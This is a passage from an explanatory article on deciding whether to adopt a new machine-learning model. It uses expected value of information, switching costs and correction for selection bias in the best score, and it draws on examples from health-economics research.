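If switching is free, the company should adopt B at once, as Claxton's rule implies, and go back to A if the test goes badly. If adoption costs $2,000, waiting is better, because the company avoids spending the money in the half of cases where B turns out worse. *An Efficient Method for Computing Expected Value of Sample Information* describes the same trade-off for new medicines, where a health service can approve a drug while research continues or wait for the results. Large unrecoverable costs favour waiting.

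The calculation should include the effort of reversing a decision, because a significance test requires the same evidence for a change that takes a minute to undo as for one that takes a year.

#### Selection bias in the best score

Claxton's rule requires an unbiased estimate of the gain, and the highest of many scores tends to overstate it. In the earlier example, a developer tries 20 useless variants of A with one run each, and the best appears 0.75 points better. At the original prices, that variant seems to avoid $7,500 of errors for $5,000 of extra cost. It actually avoids none, so adopting it would lose $5,000.

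A strict significance threshold would prevent many such mistakes, which is the best practical argument for having one. But it would also reject real gains and leave the winner's score inflated, so it is better to correct the estimate. The developer can do this by running the winner again or, without new runs, by using the earlier prior based on past candidates, which has a standard deviation of 0.2 points. If a single run has noise with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, the best estimate of any one variant's gain is a fifth of the measured gain. Here that is 0.15 points, worth $1,500, so the developer keeps A without any test.

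#### The value of more runs

Choosing B today doesn't mean that the evidence is good enough to stop collecting data. More data can improve the decision only by changing it. *A Pragmatic Bayesian Adaptive Trial Design Based on the Value of Information* gives the rule for medical trials: continue only if the expected improvement in the decision is worth more than the cost of collecting the data.

*Practical metrics for establishing the health benefits of research* gives the example of a health programme expected to save 1,868 years of healthy life. The same money would save 1,500 years elsewhere, so the programme should go ahead. It might work less well than expected, and more research could reveal this, but the expected gain from that research is only 59 years, so a funder should pay no more than $17,800 for it.

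More training runs of A and B would be nearly worthless at the original prices. The estimated loss from adopting B is $2,000, and there is about a 0.5% chance that B is worth adopting. Weighting the possible dollar gains by their probabilities gives a value of about $2 over 10 million requests for knowing B's average gain on this test set exactly. One more pair of runs would almost certainly cost more than that.

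With only 10,000 test items, where B had a 21% chance of being worth adopting, perfect knowledge would be worth about $300 and would have to come from new test items. The value grows with the number of requests, so for a billion requests it would be about $30,000, which could pay for a lot of labelling. *Bayesian Decision Curve Analysis With Bayesdca* makes the same calculation for a model that detects ovarian cancer. The remaining uncertainty leads to at most three missed cases a year if doctors make 1,000 decisions with the model, and at most 30 if they make 10,000.

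These calculations apply to someone who has to choose a model and knows roughly what errors cost. Significance tests are still useful to researchers who publish a method without a particular decision or cost in mind, because the tests limit false claims.
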